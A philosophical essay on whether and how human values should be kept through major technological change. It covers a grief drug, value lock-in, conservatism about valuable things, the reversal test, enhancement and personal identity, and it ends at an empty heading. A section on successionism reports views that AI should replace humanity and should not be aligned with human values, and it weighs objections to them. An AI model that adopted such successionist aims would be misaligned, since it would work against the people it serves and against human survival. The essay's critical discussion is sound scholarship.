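# Preserving human values through major technological change, and how fast such change should come

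## What would it mean for human values to survive a great change?

Most inventions give people new means to ends they already have, but a few could change the ends themselves. These include drugs that act on mood or attachment, genetic and neural enhancement, and artificial intelligence that advises people, persuades them or acts in their place. Some philosophers hold that people should think such changes through before making them, and should make them slowly enough to remain recognisably themselves. Critics reply that nobody can judge a deep change in advance, that delay also harms people, or that rivals will not wait. The dispute draws on older work about what it means to care about something and what makes someone the same person over time.

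A drug against grief is a useful first case because the change is easy to picture and a modest version may already exist. Unpublished's *The Pill That Promises to Cure Grief* (2025) describes naltrexone, introduced in 1984 to treat alcohol and opioid addiction, as a contender to be the world's first grief pill. A much stronger drug, taken once, might leave memory and affection for the living intact but prevent a person from feeling any grief when a husband, parent or friend dies. If everyone who took it were content and nobody asked for an antidote, what, if anything, would they have lost?

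In *Love and Death*, the philosopher Dan Moller (2007) imagined nearly the same people. His Super-resilient are aliens "or modified humans" who would walk through fire for a spouse, yet when the spouse drops dead, they shrug and see what is on television. Many remarry within weeks. They pity ordinary humans for having to get through weeks of deep grief.

A philosopher answering a question on the website AskPhilosophers defended the drug by separating the painful feelings in grief from the thoughts of the lost person. The philosopher held that people do not value grief for these feelings, and concluded that anyone who takes aspirin for a headache should take the pill. Moller calls a more general form of this view the Adaptive Theory, which holds that the best reaction to a loss is whichever one most promotes the interests of the person who suffered it. Some data support this view. In one study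 that Moller cites, nearly half of the bereaved spouses did not show even mild depression. In another, bereavement had a significant effect on symptoms only at two months after the death, and about a tenth of bereaved people feel markedly better afterwards. Some people never recover, but many are already part of the way to Super-resilience without any drug, so objecting to the drug is to some degree objecting to human nature as it is.

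Moller rejects the obvious complaint that people who do not grieve never cared. Their sacrifices for the living are good evidence that they did care, and the adaptation sets in only after the death. He finds two other losses. The first is that people matter less to each other than they thought. How much a player matters to a baseball team depends partly on what happens when the player leaves, and if a wife's death has little effect on her husband's life, she mattered less to that life than both of them supposed. The second is a loss of insight. People grasp the worth of things partly by feeling it, so a survivor who feels nothing can know all the facts and still fail to register what has gone. Aaron Smuts, in a later paper also called *Love and Death*, thinks this blindness is the lesser worry. In his view, people are dismayed that the survivor will simply no longer care for the person who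 died.

Moller puts the Sub-resilient at the opposite extreme. Their grief is as raw after half a century as after half an hour. He grants that ordinary resilience may be best overall and claims only that it has drawbacks that are easy to overlook, which is enough for a critic of the drug to start from.

None of these losses would show up in a survey of the users. The drug would make them content whether or not they had lost something, so their contentment is not evidence either way. People who have not taken it are hardly neutral either, since they judge it with the same attachments that the drug would alter. A commenter on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics attributed the fear to the difficulty people have identifying with the self who would exist after grief.

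### Things, values and people

Preserving human values can mean preserving the things people value (such as friendships, crafts and places), the values people hold, or the people who hold them. In *The Afterlife*, lectures on why the survival of humanity matters to people now alive, Scheffler (2012) counts institutions, practices and ways of life among the things people value, along with physical objects.

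People can lose their attachment to something while the thing itself survives, or the reverse. The drug doesn't affect the marriage while both partners live. After the wife dies, her letters and the garden she planted are still there, and the widower is healthy and cheerful, but he has lost his attachment to her and would throw out the letters if he needed the drawer. A widower who refused the drug has lost the marriage but still values it, which is why he grieves. Values can also outlive everyone who first held them. Scheffler describes traditions as practices whose organising purpose is to carry what people value beyond the life of any one individual or generation, and a mourning custom can do this for centuries. Whether the cheerful widower is still the same man in the sense that matters is a question about personal identity, which would be far more pressing if the drug affected all his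 attachments.

Defenders of preservation disagree about which of these to protect. *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (Nebel 2021) groups their positions as forms of value conservatism, the view that existing valuable or valued things give us reasons to keep them, even against somewhat better replacements. Nebel reads G. A. Cohen as wanting to keep existing things that are valuable for more than their usefulness, and Scheffler as wanting to keep valuable things that people actually value. Nebel himself starts from things worth caring about for their own sake, above all people, and from what is good for them. The choice affects how we judge the drug. If the widower's reason to keep the letters came from his valuing them, the drug that cured his grief also removed his reason to mind the loss, but if the reason came from the letters themselves, it remains whatever he now feels.

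### What valuing involves

To value something is to care about it in a lasting way, to see reasons to protect it, and to be open to loss through it. On Scheffler's more exact analysis, someone who values a thing believes that it is valuable and treats certain facts about it as reasons when deciding what to do. She is also susceptible to various emotions about it, depending on how it fares, and experiences those emotions as deserved. In an interview with Marshall, in *Death Afterlife Justice and Value*, Scheffler stressed that this account describes what people do when they value something and leaves open what makes anything valuable.

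A person can believe that something is worth preserving without valuing it. Nebel, for instance, thinks he has some reason to preserve opera and Slavic literature, but he does not value them. Similarly, a civilisation could hold every correct belief about Bach and store his scores safely, yet have nobody left who cared to listen to his music.

On Scheffler's account, the drug leaves the belief and most of the reasons in place but removes part of the emotional susceptibility. Its users still feel joy and worry over the living, but they no longer feel grief, the emotion that fits a death. Whether they still value their spouses in the full sense depends on how closely one ties caring to vulnerability. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, whom Moller quotes, held that a person who cares about something makes himself vulnerable to losses. Moller thinks ordinary bereavement shows that caring can exist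 without such vulnerability, since people who recover within months had plainly cared. So the drug's users are a borderline case, and a defender of the drug can reasonably say that they value their spouses for as long as they have them.

### Value drift and lock-in

Value drift is change in what people care about that comes from pressures or accidents rather than from reasons they would accept. Suppose doctors first give the grief drug only to patients whose mourning never lifts. Employers get used to bereaved staff returning within days. Mourners who decline the drug begin to look self-indulgent, funerals get shorter, and two generations later hardly anyone understands why people used to keep a dead parent's letters. Nobody ever concluded, for a reason, that the dead matter less, though a majority may have supported each step when it came. By contrast, a society has not drifted if it abandons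 the compulsory seclusion of widows because it has come to see the custom as unjust, even though its mourning has changed at least as much.

The phrase "would accept" makes the definition awkward, because whether a change is drift always depends on whose acceptance counts. People on the drug would accept nearly anything it had done to their mourning, but people before the drug might accept none of it.

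Lock-in is a state in which one set of values or institutions becomes very hard to change for a very long time. The entry *Value lock-in*, on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, defines it more strictly, as a state in which nobody can any longer alter the values that determine the long-term future. The philosopher William MacAskill thinks that requiring change to be impossible leaves out central cases, since rulers might be able to change their society but never do it. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which a feature is locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty before then about how it would turn out in the long run, and there is much less afterwards. In their "global value lock-in", many different values might have prevailed before the event, but afterwards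 all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt others. MacAskill accepts that no sharp line divides lock-in from weaker kinds of lasting influence.

Two of the routes he describes resemble the grief drug on a larger scale. People may learn to edit their own preferences, and someone could then choose a preference that protects itself, such as the wish to obey a certain religious teacher and to keep wanting to. Or a regime could design its future citizens to approve of it, and it would not need to watch them because they would never rebel. Their contentment, like that of the drug's users, would be no argument in its favour. Values could also drift for a century and then become locked in wherever they had ended up.

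Freezing today's values would stop drift by causing lock-in. MacAskill cites the physicist Max Planck's suggestion that science usually advances as older scientists die and newer ones with better views replace them. He thinks moral progress may work the same way. If so, a generation that could fix its children's convictions might end that progress.

Preserving the capacity to value and revise is a different aim. It requires people who can be moved by things, notice reasons and change their minds because of them, but it leaves open which values they end up with. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin comes close to this aim in her comments on Scheffler's lectures. According to a reader's summary, *Shiffrin, Seana Valentine* (2014), she holds that some valuable things need to end and that values can change. She finds the end of the world dispiriting because the whole practice of valuing and acting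 on reasons would be lost, with valuable things disappearing "for no reason or for bad reasons". She would find human extinction less troubling if another rational species followed that appreciated what humans had valued and why.

A drawback of Shiffrin's position is that a world could keep the capacity intact and still gradually lose every friendship, craft and place that anyone now loves, each for a good reason. The position also doesn't settle the case of the drug until someone works out what grief contributes to judgment. If emotions are among the means by which people perceive value, as Moller tentatively proposes, then a population without grief would lack one of those means when it revised its values. He points to patients with emotional disorders who often fail at certain games of chance because bad outcomes no longer strike them as bad. But those patients have lost much more than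 grief, and a drug that removed only grief might harm judgment far less.

### The argument in five premises

The argument for thinking first and moving slowly runs as follows.

1. Much that matters depends on particular things and on people who value them.
2. Technology can alter both the things and the people.
3. Some of these alterations are irreversible, or change the people who would judge them.
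4. Deliberation beforehand can sort good changes from bad ones.
5. The delay is affordable.

Therefore, people should deliberate about large changes before making them, and should pace them, which means deliberately setting their speed, size and order.

In a thought experiment that bears on premise 1, Scheffler imagines a woman who learns that she will live a normal life but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after her death. He expects that much of what she does, from cancer research to having children, would seem less worth doing, although the prospect of her own death never had that effect. If so, what matters to people now depends heavily on others living after them. The philosopher Susan Wolf disagrees. According to the review *Death and the Afterlife*, she thinks people facing extinction should in time "snap out of it" and go on creating beauty and helping each other.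 That would weaken the premise without refuting it, since the people she describes still value things while they last. The premise would be false if goodness were an impersonal quantity like mass, a view Nebel traces to the philosopher G. E. Moore. Replacing one three-gram object with another leaves the total mass unchanged, and on Moore's view replacing one good thing with an equally good one likewise loses nothing.

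Technology can clearly destroy particular things, so only premise 2's claim about people is open to challenge. That claim would be false if human attachments were so stable that drugs, implants and machines could change them only superficially. Moller cites research on adaptation which found that almost no event has a significant effect on happiness beyond about three months. This doesn't show that attachments are stable, because someone can return to an old level of happiness while caring about quite different things.

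Premise 3 is false if people can undo every important change and, having lived through it, would still want to undo it when they should. It is also false if the effects of every change fade over long periods. Sceptics about lasting influence point out that civilisation has always been in flux. MacAskill answers that this flux could still end in a lasting state, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but then settles in one slot.

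Moller's evidence casts doubt on premise 4. Academics expect being denied tenure to ruin their happiness, and people expect winning the lottery to secure it, but both groups are largely wrong. People who misjudge how they will feel after familiar events may be no better at predicting what they would care about after an unfamiliar one. If so, deliberation would sort nothing, and the premise would be false. It would also be false if the people deliberating merely endorsed whatever they were used to.

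Premise 5 fails if waiting does more harm than the mistakes it prevents, or if it prevents none because others go ahead regardless. With the grief drug, waiting would harm the bereaved, especially those who never recover. It might also lead to some deaths, since the risk of death rises sharply after the loss of a spouse, though Moller doubts that grief explains most of this rise. A spouse's non-fatal stay in hospital can carry a comparable risk for the partner, which suggests to him that the main cause is how much couples depend on each other day to day.

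The consequences depend on which premise is false. If premise 3 is false, people could try the drug and stop if it went badly. If premise 4 is false, the stakes remain but deliberation doesn't help, so people must choose between refusing the change and gambling on it. If only premise 5 is false, people may have to deliberate while the change is already under way. Even if all five premises are true, they concern "much" of what matters and "some" alterations, while the conclusion covers large changes in general. Anyone who relies on the argument therefore also needs a way to tell in advance which changes are dangerous.

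## Why keep what we value if something better could replace it?

If much of what matters lies in particular things, people should sometimes turn down a better thing to keep the one they have. In *An Evaluative Conservative Case for Biomedical Enhancement*, Danaher gives the example of a woman who has a deep, affectionate bond with her dog, Fido. Someone offers her a new dog, Rex, in exchange for Fido and assures her that her bond with Rex would be even deeper. She believes this but keeps Fido. Danaher thinks many people would do the same, partly because Fido is himself a source of value and partly because of the history she and Fido share.

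If she doubted the offer, keeping Fido would be ordinary caution. Conservatives in the tradition of Edmund Burke recommend such caution because existing arrangements can embody knowledge that nobody can spell out. Value conservatism goes further, giving her a reason to keep Fido even when she is certain that Rex would be better.

### Three grounds for keeping Fido

*Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) described the conservative attitude as a bias towards retaining what is of value, even when something of greater value could replace it. In a passage that Nebel quotes, Cohen imagined someone who happily destroys a fine statue to make an only somewhat better one. Cohen thought this person was wrong to treat the statue as a "vessel of aesthetic value" and should have cared about the statue itself rather than the amount of beauty in it.

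Nebel agrees that people should care about the statue itself, but he denies that Cohen's conclusion follows. Suppose someone treasures a dress that belonged to Princess Diana, then loses it but gains another of Diana's dresses that is just as valuable for the same reason. Nebel finds it far from obvious that she has much to regret, even though she never treated either dress as a mere means. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, supports this with a painter from one of Scheffler's examples. The painter cares about making particular paintings, not about the total value of art, and she might destroy one of her canvases to paint another that she knows will be worse. She has no bias towards what already exists, even though she is clearly not trying to maximise value.

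Cohen's principle also protects too much. A chalk drawing on a pavement and a pleasant sensation can both be valuable for their own sake, yet nobody has reason to keep the drawing forever or to cling to one pleasure when a better one is available. Another problem is that the principle favours whatever exists now. Nebel imagines that All Souls, Cohen's Oxford college, becomes a Christian rock record label, among other changes, and that the fellows can undo the changes straight afterwards. A conservative should surely want the old college back, but Cohen's principle gives the fellows some reason to keep the new one, provided it has some value of its own, and no reason to restore the old one.

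Scheffler thinks the reason to keep something comes from people's attitudes towards it. Valuing something includes seeing reasons to preserve it, and if the thing is worth valuing, those reasons are real. He adds that people become attached only to things they are acquainted with, and nobody can be acquainted with a thing that doesn't exist yet, so attachment favours existing things over possible ones. This account handles All Souls better, since the fellows are still attached to the old college and have had no time to grow fond of the new one. But Nebel thinks people also have reason to preserve a great ecosystem that nobody appreciates, or a beautiful planet too remote for anyone to know, and an account based on actual valuing has trouble explaining why.

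Nebel's own argument rests on concern for the good of whatever is worth caring about for its own sake, above all people. We have reason to preserve such a thing when, and because, its preservation is good for it. The principle doesn't cover pleasure, which matters only for the sake of whoever feels it. Nor does it cover the Nazi Party, because even if the party can fare well or badly, its welfare deserves no concern. Nebel explains why a replacement doesn't make up for a loss by appealing to a principle many philosophers accept, that coming into existence cannot be better for a person than never existing. Because death is a loss to the person who dies but nobody loses anything by never being created, concern for people is a reason to save them but not to create more of them.

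Nebel would extend the principle to sculptures, ecosystems and friendships, though he doesn't insist on it. Quigley doubts that Nebel's principle handles restoration any better than Cohen's does. In Nebel's examples, the new thing is plausibly worse than the old one, so unsurprisingly people want the old one back. If the new All Souls were just as worth caring about as the old one, destroying it to restore the old one would harm it, whereas the old college has already been harmed.

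The case for keeping Fido depends on which account we use. On Cohen's account, Fido gets no special protection just for being an existing dog, because Rex exists too and the exchange need not kill either of them. But the exchange would destroy an existing friendship, and the better one that would replace it doesn't exist yet. On Scheffler's account, the woman's reason comes from her attachment to Fido, so it might weaken if she spent a month with both dogs. On Nebel's account, much depends on how Fido would fare. If he would pine for her, she has a reason to keep him, but Rex may have as much to gain from a good home. If the seller had not yet bred Rex, his future happiness would give her no reason of this kind, because a puppy that never exists is not deprived of anything.

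### How much better is better enough?

A conservative can state the bias as a rule that we should replace something only if the new thing is more valuable by more than some margin k. Suppose k is 10 and life with Fido is worth 50 on some scale. The woman would then turn down life with Rex if it were worth 58 but accept it if it were worth 65. A k of zero would mean always choosing the more valuable option, and an infinite k would mean never replacing anything of value.

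Cohen wanted a position in between but never said where it lay. Sass, in *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism*, notes that Cohen's bias against replacing things with more valuable ones holds only "within limits". *The Truth in Conservatism* (Harry, 2007) quotes a passage in which Cohen asks readers not to expect him to say how far this truth should prevail when it conflicts with others.

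k can't consist only of the drawbacks of switching. A maximiser would also count the woman's guilt, Fido's distress and the risk that the seller is wrong, so they belong in the two values she is comparing. If k is a separate margin, it must be whatever is left after she has counted them.

Quigley would in effect base the margin k on people's attachment to the things that make up their lives, since breaking an attachment hurts. He defends some disposition to accept what one has, because a person who is always striving for improvement may be less happy, even if most of the striving succeeds. But nobody should put up with too many defects in a marriage, so k should be large enough to let people settle without keeping them in a bad marriage. Quigley grants that this is compatible with sophisticated maximising, so it may not be the sort of margin Cohen had in mind. It also makes k depend on psychology,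 so a drug that loosened people's attachments would lower it.

On Nebel's view, k would reflect how much the old thing itself would lose by being replaced, which is nothing for a pleasure and a great deal for a person. Sass suggests that the reasons to preserve some historic things may be out of proportion to their value. That would make k a multiplier instead of a fixed sum. A fixed sum protects things of little value far too much and very valuable things hardly at all. Suppose an old chair is worth 2 and a cathedral 1,000. With a fixed margin of 10, the owner keeps the chair until someone offers one worth more than 12, but a city could demolish the cathedral for a building worth 1,011. With a multiplier of 1.5, the thresholds are 3 and 1,500.

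The rule also gives odd results over a series of changes. With k at 10, a town that considers five small improvements one at a time, each worth 6, refuses all of them, but it accepts a single upheaval worth 30. Anyone who wants change to be gradual will want the opposite. If each step is worth 11 instead, the town accepts all five and may end up with nothing it started with, although nobody decided to replace the town. To avoid both results, people would have to judge the series as a whole or require a larger margin for changes that replace more at once.

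### Is the margin only a bias?

Some reluctance to exchange things has nothing to do with their value. Slides from the National Academies describe an experiment in which one group of students received mugs for filling in a questionnaire and another group received chocolate bars. The students could then trade, but about 90 percent kept what they had. If the groups were the same size and had similar tastes, half of the students would have received the item they liked less, whatever share preferred mugs. So half should have traded if everyone chose by taste.

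None of the three grounds would justify this reluctance to trade. Trading doesn't destroy the mug or the chocolate, the students had owned their gifts for only minutes, and neither object has any welfare to protect. So at least some of what feels like loyalty is status quo bias, a preference for the way things are just because they are that way.

*The reversal test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposes the following check on people's judgments about major changes, to correct for this bias in ethics. Its main example is a safe and affordable way to raise human intelligence.

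1. Someone objects that raising intelligence would have bad consequences overall.
2. The objector then considers lowering it instead.
3. If lowering it also seems bad overall, the objector has to explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side. Only a few of the possible levels can be local optima, so it would be a coincidence if people already happened to be at one.
4. If no good explanation is available, the objection probably comes from status quo bias.

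Bostrom and Ord accept that people can often meet the reversal test's challenge (the LessWrong entry *Reversal test* quotes the passage), so the test doesn't rule out every preference for the status quo. But they conclude that the consequentialist case for cognitive enhancement is very strong once people remove status quo bias.

The test applies naturally to the grief drug. The drug's opponents think less grief would be worse, but few of them would want more if that meant living like Moller's Sub-resilient, whose grief is still raw after fifty years. They therefore need a reason to think that people now grieve about the right amount.

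Bostrom and Ord aimed the reversal test at people who think a change would be bad overall. A value conservative can instead admit that the change would be an improvement but say it isn't a large enough one. If a change must bring a gain of more than k to be worth making, it is consistent to refuse both a rise and a fall in a trait when neither would bring that much gain, even if the present level is not the best. But the conservative then has to concede that enhanced people would be better off and defend k on independent grounds. People's reluctance can't be the only evidence for k, because that reluctance is what Bostrom and Ord have called into question.

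A better reply is that the test works on quantities, while value conservatism is about particular things. An entry on an effective altruism forum, also called *The reversal test*, notes that the test applies to decisions that would move away from the status quo along a continuous dimension. Intelligence and the strength of grief are such dimensions, but exchanging Fido for Rex is not a move along one, and it has no opposite to consider. A conservative who opposes cognitive enhancement therefore has to name the particular friendships, crafts or institutions that would disappear if people became cleverer, because the present average intelligence is not itself something to cherish.

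Bostrom and Ord also propose a double reversal test, which helps distinguish the two concerns. In this test, a chemical in the water supply threatens to lower everyone's intelligence, and people take a permanent gene therapy that exactly offsets it. Years later the chemical is about to disappear, which will leave people more intelligent than they have ever been. Someone who wanted to conserve the old level of intelligence would have to support reversing the therapy to prevent this. Most people would probably oppose reversing it, which suggests that they never cared about the level itself. Someone who wants to conserve particular things can also oppose reversing it, unless the rise in intelligence would make people lose things they cherish.

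### Counting history as part of the value

Sass raises a different doubt. A maximising consequentialist, who thinks an action is right only if no alternative would produce more total value, can also refuse many of the exchanges Cohen refuses. The consequentialist can count a thing's history as part of its value. The pen Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation is plausibly worth more than an identical pen he never touched. The old traditions of All Souls may have value in themselves and may also keep up the college's morale.

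Suppose a town hall has 40 units of value from its beauty and usefulness and 30 from its history, and the office block that would replace it has 65. The consequentialist keeps the hall, because 70 is more than 65. A conservative who left history out of the sum and used a margin k of 30 would also keep it, and the two would agree about any other office block. Such cases can't show that anyone needs k. The consequentialist can also say when the hall should go, such as when it becomes a fire hazard and the repairs cost more than it is worth, whereas Cohen can appeal only to limits he doesn't specify.

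Sass separates the two views by stipulating that an old and a new building have exactly the same value, with everything counted. If there still seems to be more reason to keep the old one, that could remain true even when the new one is slightly better, which the consequentialist has to deny. The consequentialist can fairly answer that people are bad at obeying stipulations and still think of the old building as more valuable, so the example is inconclusive.

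Maximisers who count history differ more clearly from conservatives over history that hasn't happened yet. The office block may be historic in two hundred years. A maximiser who counts history has to count that too, with a discount for the chance that the block won't last, while a conservative sees more reason to keep the history that already exists. Sass suggests that this reason comes from respect for a cultural heritage, or from the virtue of cultivating the right connection with it. Neither explanation applies to Fido, because Sass's account covers only things that people have broadly shared reasons to preserve, and hardly anyone but his owner has reason to care about Fido's past.

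### A conservative case for enhancement

Danaher reports that Cohen thought his own view gave powerful reasons to oppose human enhancement. But keeping one thing sometimes means changing another, and Danaher credits Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, with observing that the same conservatism can support some enhancements. Life extension would preserve lives that people already value, and mood drugs might preserve existing relationships, which is roughly the reverse of what the grief drug does.

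Danaher himself goes further and assumes that people ought to keep their present values rather than adopt possible future ones, even better ones. He argues that automation threatens our present values and that biomedical enhancement, which acts on the body directly or becomes part of it, could help protect them. He concludes that people should prioritize developing it.

Danaher's clearest example is a surgeon who has spent a lifetime mastering precise movements and learning how the body works. The hospital buys robots that are more precise and tire less, and it no longer needs her. Patients may do better, but she loses the work that gave her life much of its meaning. Danaher thinks the hospital could in principle have improved its results and kept her by investing in drugs that steady surgeons' hands and sharpen their concentration. He has a similar worry about government. In Massachusetts,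 a facial recognition system searched driving licence photographs for false identities, and a suspicious match triggered an automatic letter cancelling the licence. Such decisions may be accurate, but citizens can't easily understand or take part in them. Enhanced officials could do more of the matching themselves, and enhanced citizens could better understand the systems that remained.

Danaher concedes that resisting both the robots and the drugs would probably be ideal for a conservative, but he doubts it is feasible, because the incentives of capitalism drive automation and people have already made the technology part of their daily lives. Nicholas Agar, a critic of radical enhancement, notes that external tools avoid the difficulty of integrating a device with the body. Danaher answers that these tools have their own dangers, including unemployment and the decay of skills that people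 stop using.

Danaher's weakest reply concerns timing. Automation is advancing much faster than biomedical enhancement, so it may replace human workers before enhancement can help them. Danaher says that this only strengthens the case for giving enhancement priority, but that is true only if priority would bring enhancement in time. If it wouldn't, a conservative who wants to save the surgeon's job would do better to slow automation down, and the argument depends on whether anyone can.

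Danaher also shifts the focus from particular things to kinds of value. A surgeon who takes the drugs still has work, mastery and patients, but she may no longer have the craft she spent her life learning, which is closer to what Cohen wanted to keep.

### Replacing humanity

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or even good for AI to replace humanity. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Sigal Samuel describes a symposium about creating a "Worthy Successor", which Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, organised in New York in September 2025. The guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. In a report that the Center for Genetics and Society republished, Faggella says the moral aim of advanced AI should be an intelligence so wise and powerful that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future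 of life.

Faggella describes consciousness as a flame, perhaps the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and humanity as the torch that carries it for now. AI might carry it much further and have experiences of bliss and forms of moral value that humans can't imagine. If so, people who insist on keeping humanity as it is are tying their moral hopes to 23 chromosomes. Many at the symposium thought it wrong to hold such machines back, or even to align them with human values. A researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that he was at ease with human extinction because AI has learned from human writing, so the human spirit would in some sense live on. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who thinks succession is inevitable and that "we should not resist" it.

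*The Memetics of AI Successionism* attributes the appeal of successionism to the discomfort of people who work on a technology they think is dangerous, and says the view lets them see themselves as heroes. This may be true of some successionists, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, and they can reply that their opponents are all human and have their own status quo bias.

Cohen defended keeping the statue over one that was only somewhat better, but successionists promise a gain with no obvious ceiling. Whatever finite number a conservative picks for k, or for a multiplier, a large enough gain will exceed it. Cohen's complaint about vessels is more useful here, because a torch is a vessel for its flame. Someone who values people only for the consciousness they carry makes the same mistake as the happy destroyer made about the statue.

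Nebel gives a stronger answer. If humanity dies so that AI can flourish, existing people lose their lives, whereas leaving the AI unbuilt makes no machine worse off, because a being that never exists loses nothing. So concern for individuals' welfare gives no reason to make the exchange, however happy the machines would be. The successionist has to say that happiness is good in itself and that the universe should contain more of it, which is the impersonal view of value that Nebel rejects. His answer has limits, though, because conscious machines may be worth caring about for their own sakes once they exist. It is also hard to say whom it would harm if people stopped having children and nobody died early, unless things can be good or bad for humanity as a whole.

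Successionists often call their opponents speciesists, by analogy with racists. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called Elon Musk one in 2015. The philosopher Bernard Williams answered the charge in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published posthumously in 2006. He argued that it assumes a point of view outside human life, from which someone could compare humans with other beings and find that they matter less than they think, and he didn't believe that any such point of view exists. Humans matter to one another, and they can act on this without claiming to matter to the universe. Williams imagined benevolent, far-sighted aliens who arrive to manage human affairs for the best. He thought that if a human sided with them against other humans, it would be natural to ask which side that person was on.

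The question is uncomfortable because people have asked it in support of very bad causes. It also doesn't refute successionism. Even if there is no cosmic point of view, a person can care more about consciousness than about the human species, and Faggella could defend his torch as a human ideal. Williams shows only that people who don't share that ideal have no obligation to be neutral.

The blogger Scott Alexander describes two possible futures in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). In one, machines with recognisable hopes settle the galaxy, make art, quarrel about politics and remember humans fondly. In the other, an unconscious machine kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. Alexander could accept the first future but not the second. He would want our successors to be conscious, distinct individuals who care about things like art and philosophy, and he doesn't expect AI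 to meet these conditions by default.

Even if AI met all of Alexander's conditions, it would still bother him if it replaced humans by force. He imagines an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take the earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than humans and presumably just as conscious, yet he bets that even Page would want to fight them. Alexander's explanation is that the aliens would violate people's rights to life, liberty and property. He would be most willing to accept replacement by an AI that didn't use force.

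An appeal to rights answers the case of hostile aliens, but not that of the kindly ones Williams imagined. Alexander seems willing to let those rule. *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026) describes a later post in which he considers an AI of godlike intelligence and benevolence. People would only need to ask it to arrange the universe as it saw fit. Zhou recoils from this, as would anyone who values human self-government for more than its results.

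Perhaps we don't have to choose between humans and machines. In *Humble Superintelligence*, Schwitzgebel (2026) thinks there is a significant chance that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction, but he is less certain of disaster than some of his colleagues, partly because such an AI might itself be humanity, or at least much of what is worth preserving in it, and so count as "our worthy descendants". He makes the suggestion only briefly, and how much comfort it offers depends on what is worth preserving. Descendants can't preserve existing people and their attachments, but they might preserve the practice of valuing things for good reasons, which Shiffrin wanted to survive. Schwitzgebel would also like AI to have a caution somewhat like the conservative's reluctance, taking a small step towards what it thinks best and then waiting to see how others react.

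The word "descendants" may also be too strong. *Why I am not a successionist* contrasts the evolution of humans from earlier apes with an imaginary case in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. They might score higher on any objective measure of value, but they are not the chimpanzees' descendants. The essay favours slower change through actual descendants, even if that means less total value. This is a form of value conservatism that preserves a family line, and it would allow very great changes as long as each generation came from the one before.

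Many people who hope for a posthuman future want to be part of it themselves. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, complains that the label "AI successionism" hides these people, because they reject replacement by a separate AI but still want transformed versions of human beings to take over from the biological species. In a 2017 blog post quoted in The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that humans could either be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away, or work out how to merge with it. Alexander thinks that a real merger would mean rewiring every part of the brain, until it was unclear in what sense it was still the same person's brain. Merging may therefore be a less conservative choice than it sounds, even though nobody has to die.

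## How much can people change and still be themselves?

In one sense, the widower who took the grief drug is plainly the same man. He still owes whatever he owed before, and he is still his children's father. But his wife's sister might say he isn't the same man who married into her family, and she could be right too, because she means something different by "the same".

The children are talking about numerical identity, the relation that each thing has only to itself. A man of sixty is numerically identical to a certain boy if they are the same person at different times, however little they resemble each other. The sister is talking about the character and commitments that make a life someone's own. Danaher, writing for the IEET, an institute concerned with emerging technologies, calls this the evaluative sense of identity, which covers whatever makes continued existence meaningful or worthwhile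 to the person.

*Morally valuable post-human futures?*, a post on an effective altruism forum, shows how the evaluative sense can matter by itself. The writer imagines becoming Mike, a middle-aged Republican farmer in Iowa, and losing every trace of the previous self. The writer would consider this almost as bad as death, even though Mike is happy.

### Parfit on connectedness

The philosopher Derek Parfit observed in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973) that most people believe any future person must be either them or someone else. They therefore expect the question "would it still be me?" to have a definite answer, and they think a great deal depends on it. Parfit had denied both assumptions in *Personal identity* (1971). He thought identity is all-or-nothing only in its logic, while the facts it consists of are a matter of degree.

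These facts include psychological connections. A woman is connected to her earlier self when she remembers what she did then, carries out a plan she made then, or still loves the same people. Psychological connectedness consists of these direct links, and a person can have many or few of them. In another paper from 1971, *On "The importance of self-identity"*, Parfit suggested that these links are the most important thing in a person's continued existence. He thought that if someone has only weak links to a distant future self, indifference to that self may be defensible, and we could describe the life as a succession of selves.

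Parfit's best-known argument that identity isn't what matters uses an imaginary operation. Surgeons transplant each half of a woman's brain into a different body, and two people wake up with her memories and character. She can't be both of them, since they are two people, and nothing makes one a better candidate than the other, so it seems she has not survived. But if only one transplant had worked, most people would say she had survived, even though her relation to that patient would have been no closer than her relation to each of the two. In a 1976 reply to the philosopher David Lewis, Parfit argued that if her relation to each patient contains everything that matters in ordinary survival, and this relation isn't identity, then identity can't be what matters. Lewis had tried to avoid this result by saying there were two people all along, who shared a life until the operation.

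Connectedness also differs from continuity, which consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. Suppose, crudely, that a woman's psychology consists of 100 equally important features, such as memories, aims and attachments, and that she replaces the ten oldest every year. She always shares 90 features with the woman she was a year before, but after five years she has only 50 of the original features, and after ten she has none. As the lecture notes *PHL471* explain, continuity is transitive, so it passes along the whole chain, but connectedness is not. After ten years she is therefore still fully continuous with the woman she was at the start.

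If she lost ten features at random each year, about 35 of the originals would remain after ten years and only about one after 44. A slower rate would only delay this. In the same way, the town that accepted five improvements in a row could lose everything it started with, so limiting only the size of each step doesn't limit the total change.

Counting connections is too simple, though, because some matter much more than others. Pugh and colleagues describe Charles, whose pathological envy is wrecking his marriage. Anger management and psychotherapy haven't helped, so he takes a drug that reduces envy. He gives up a long-standing part of his personality for the sake of a commitment he cares about far more. A person may also mind losing a connection less if the loss brings her closer to the person she wants to be. So even someone who accepts that connectedness is what matters need not care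 less about her future self with every feature she loses.

### Agar's case against radical enhancement

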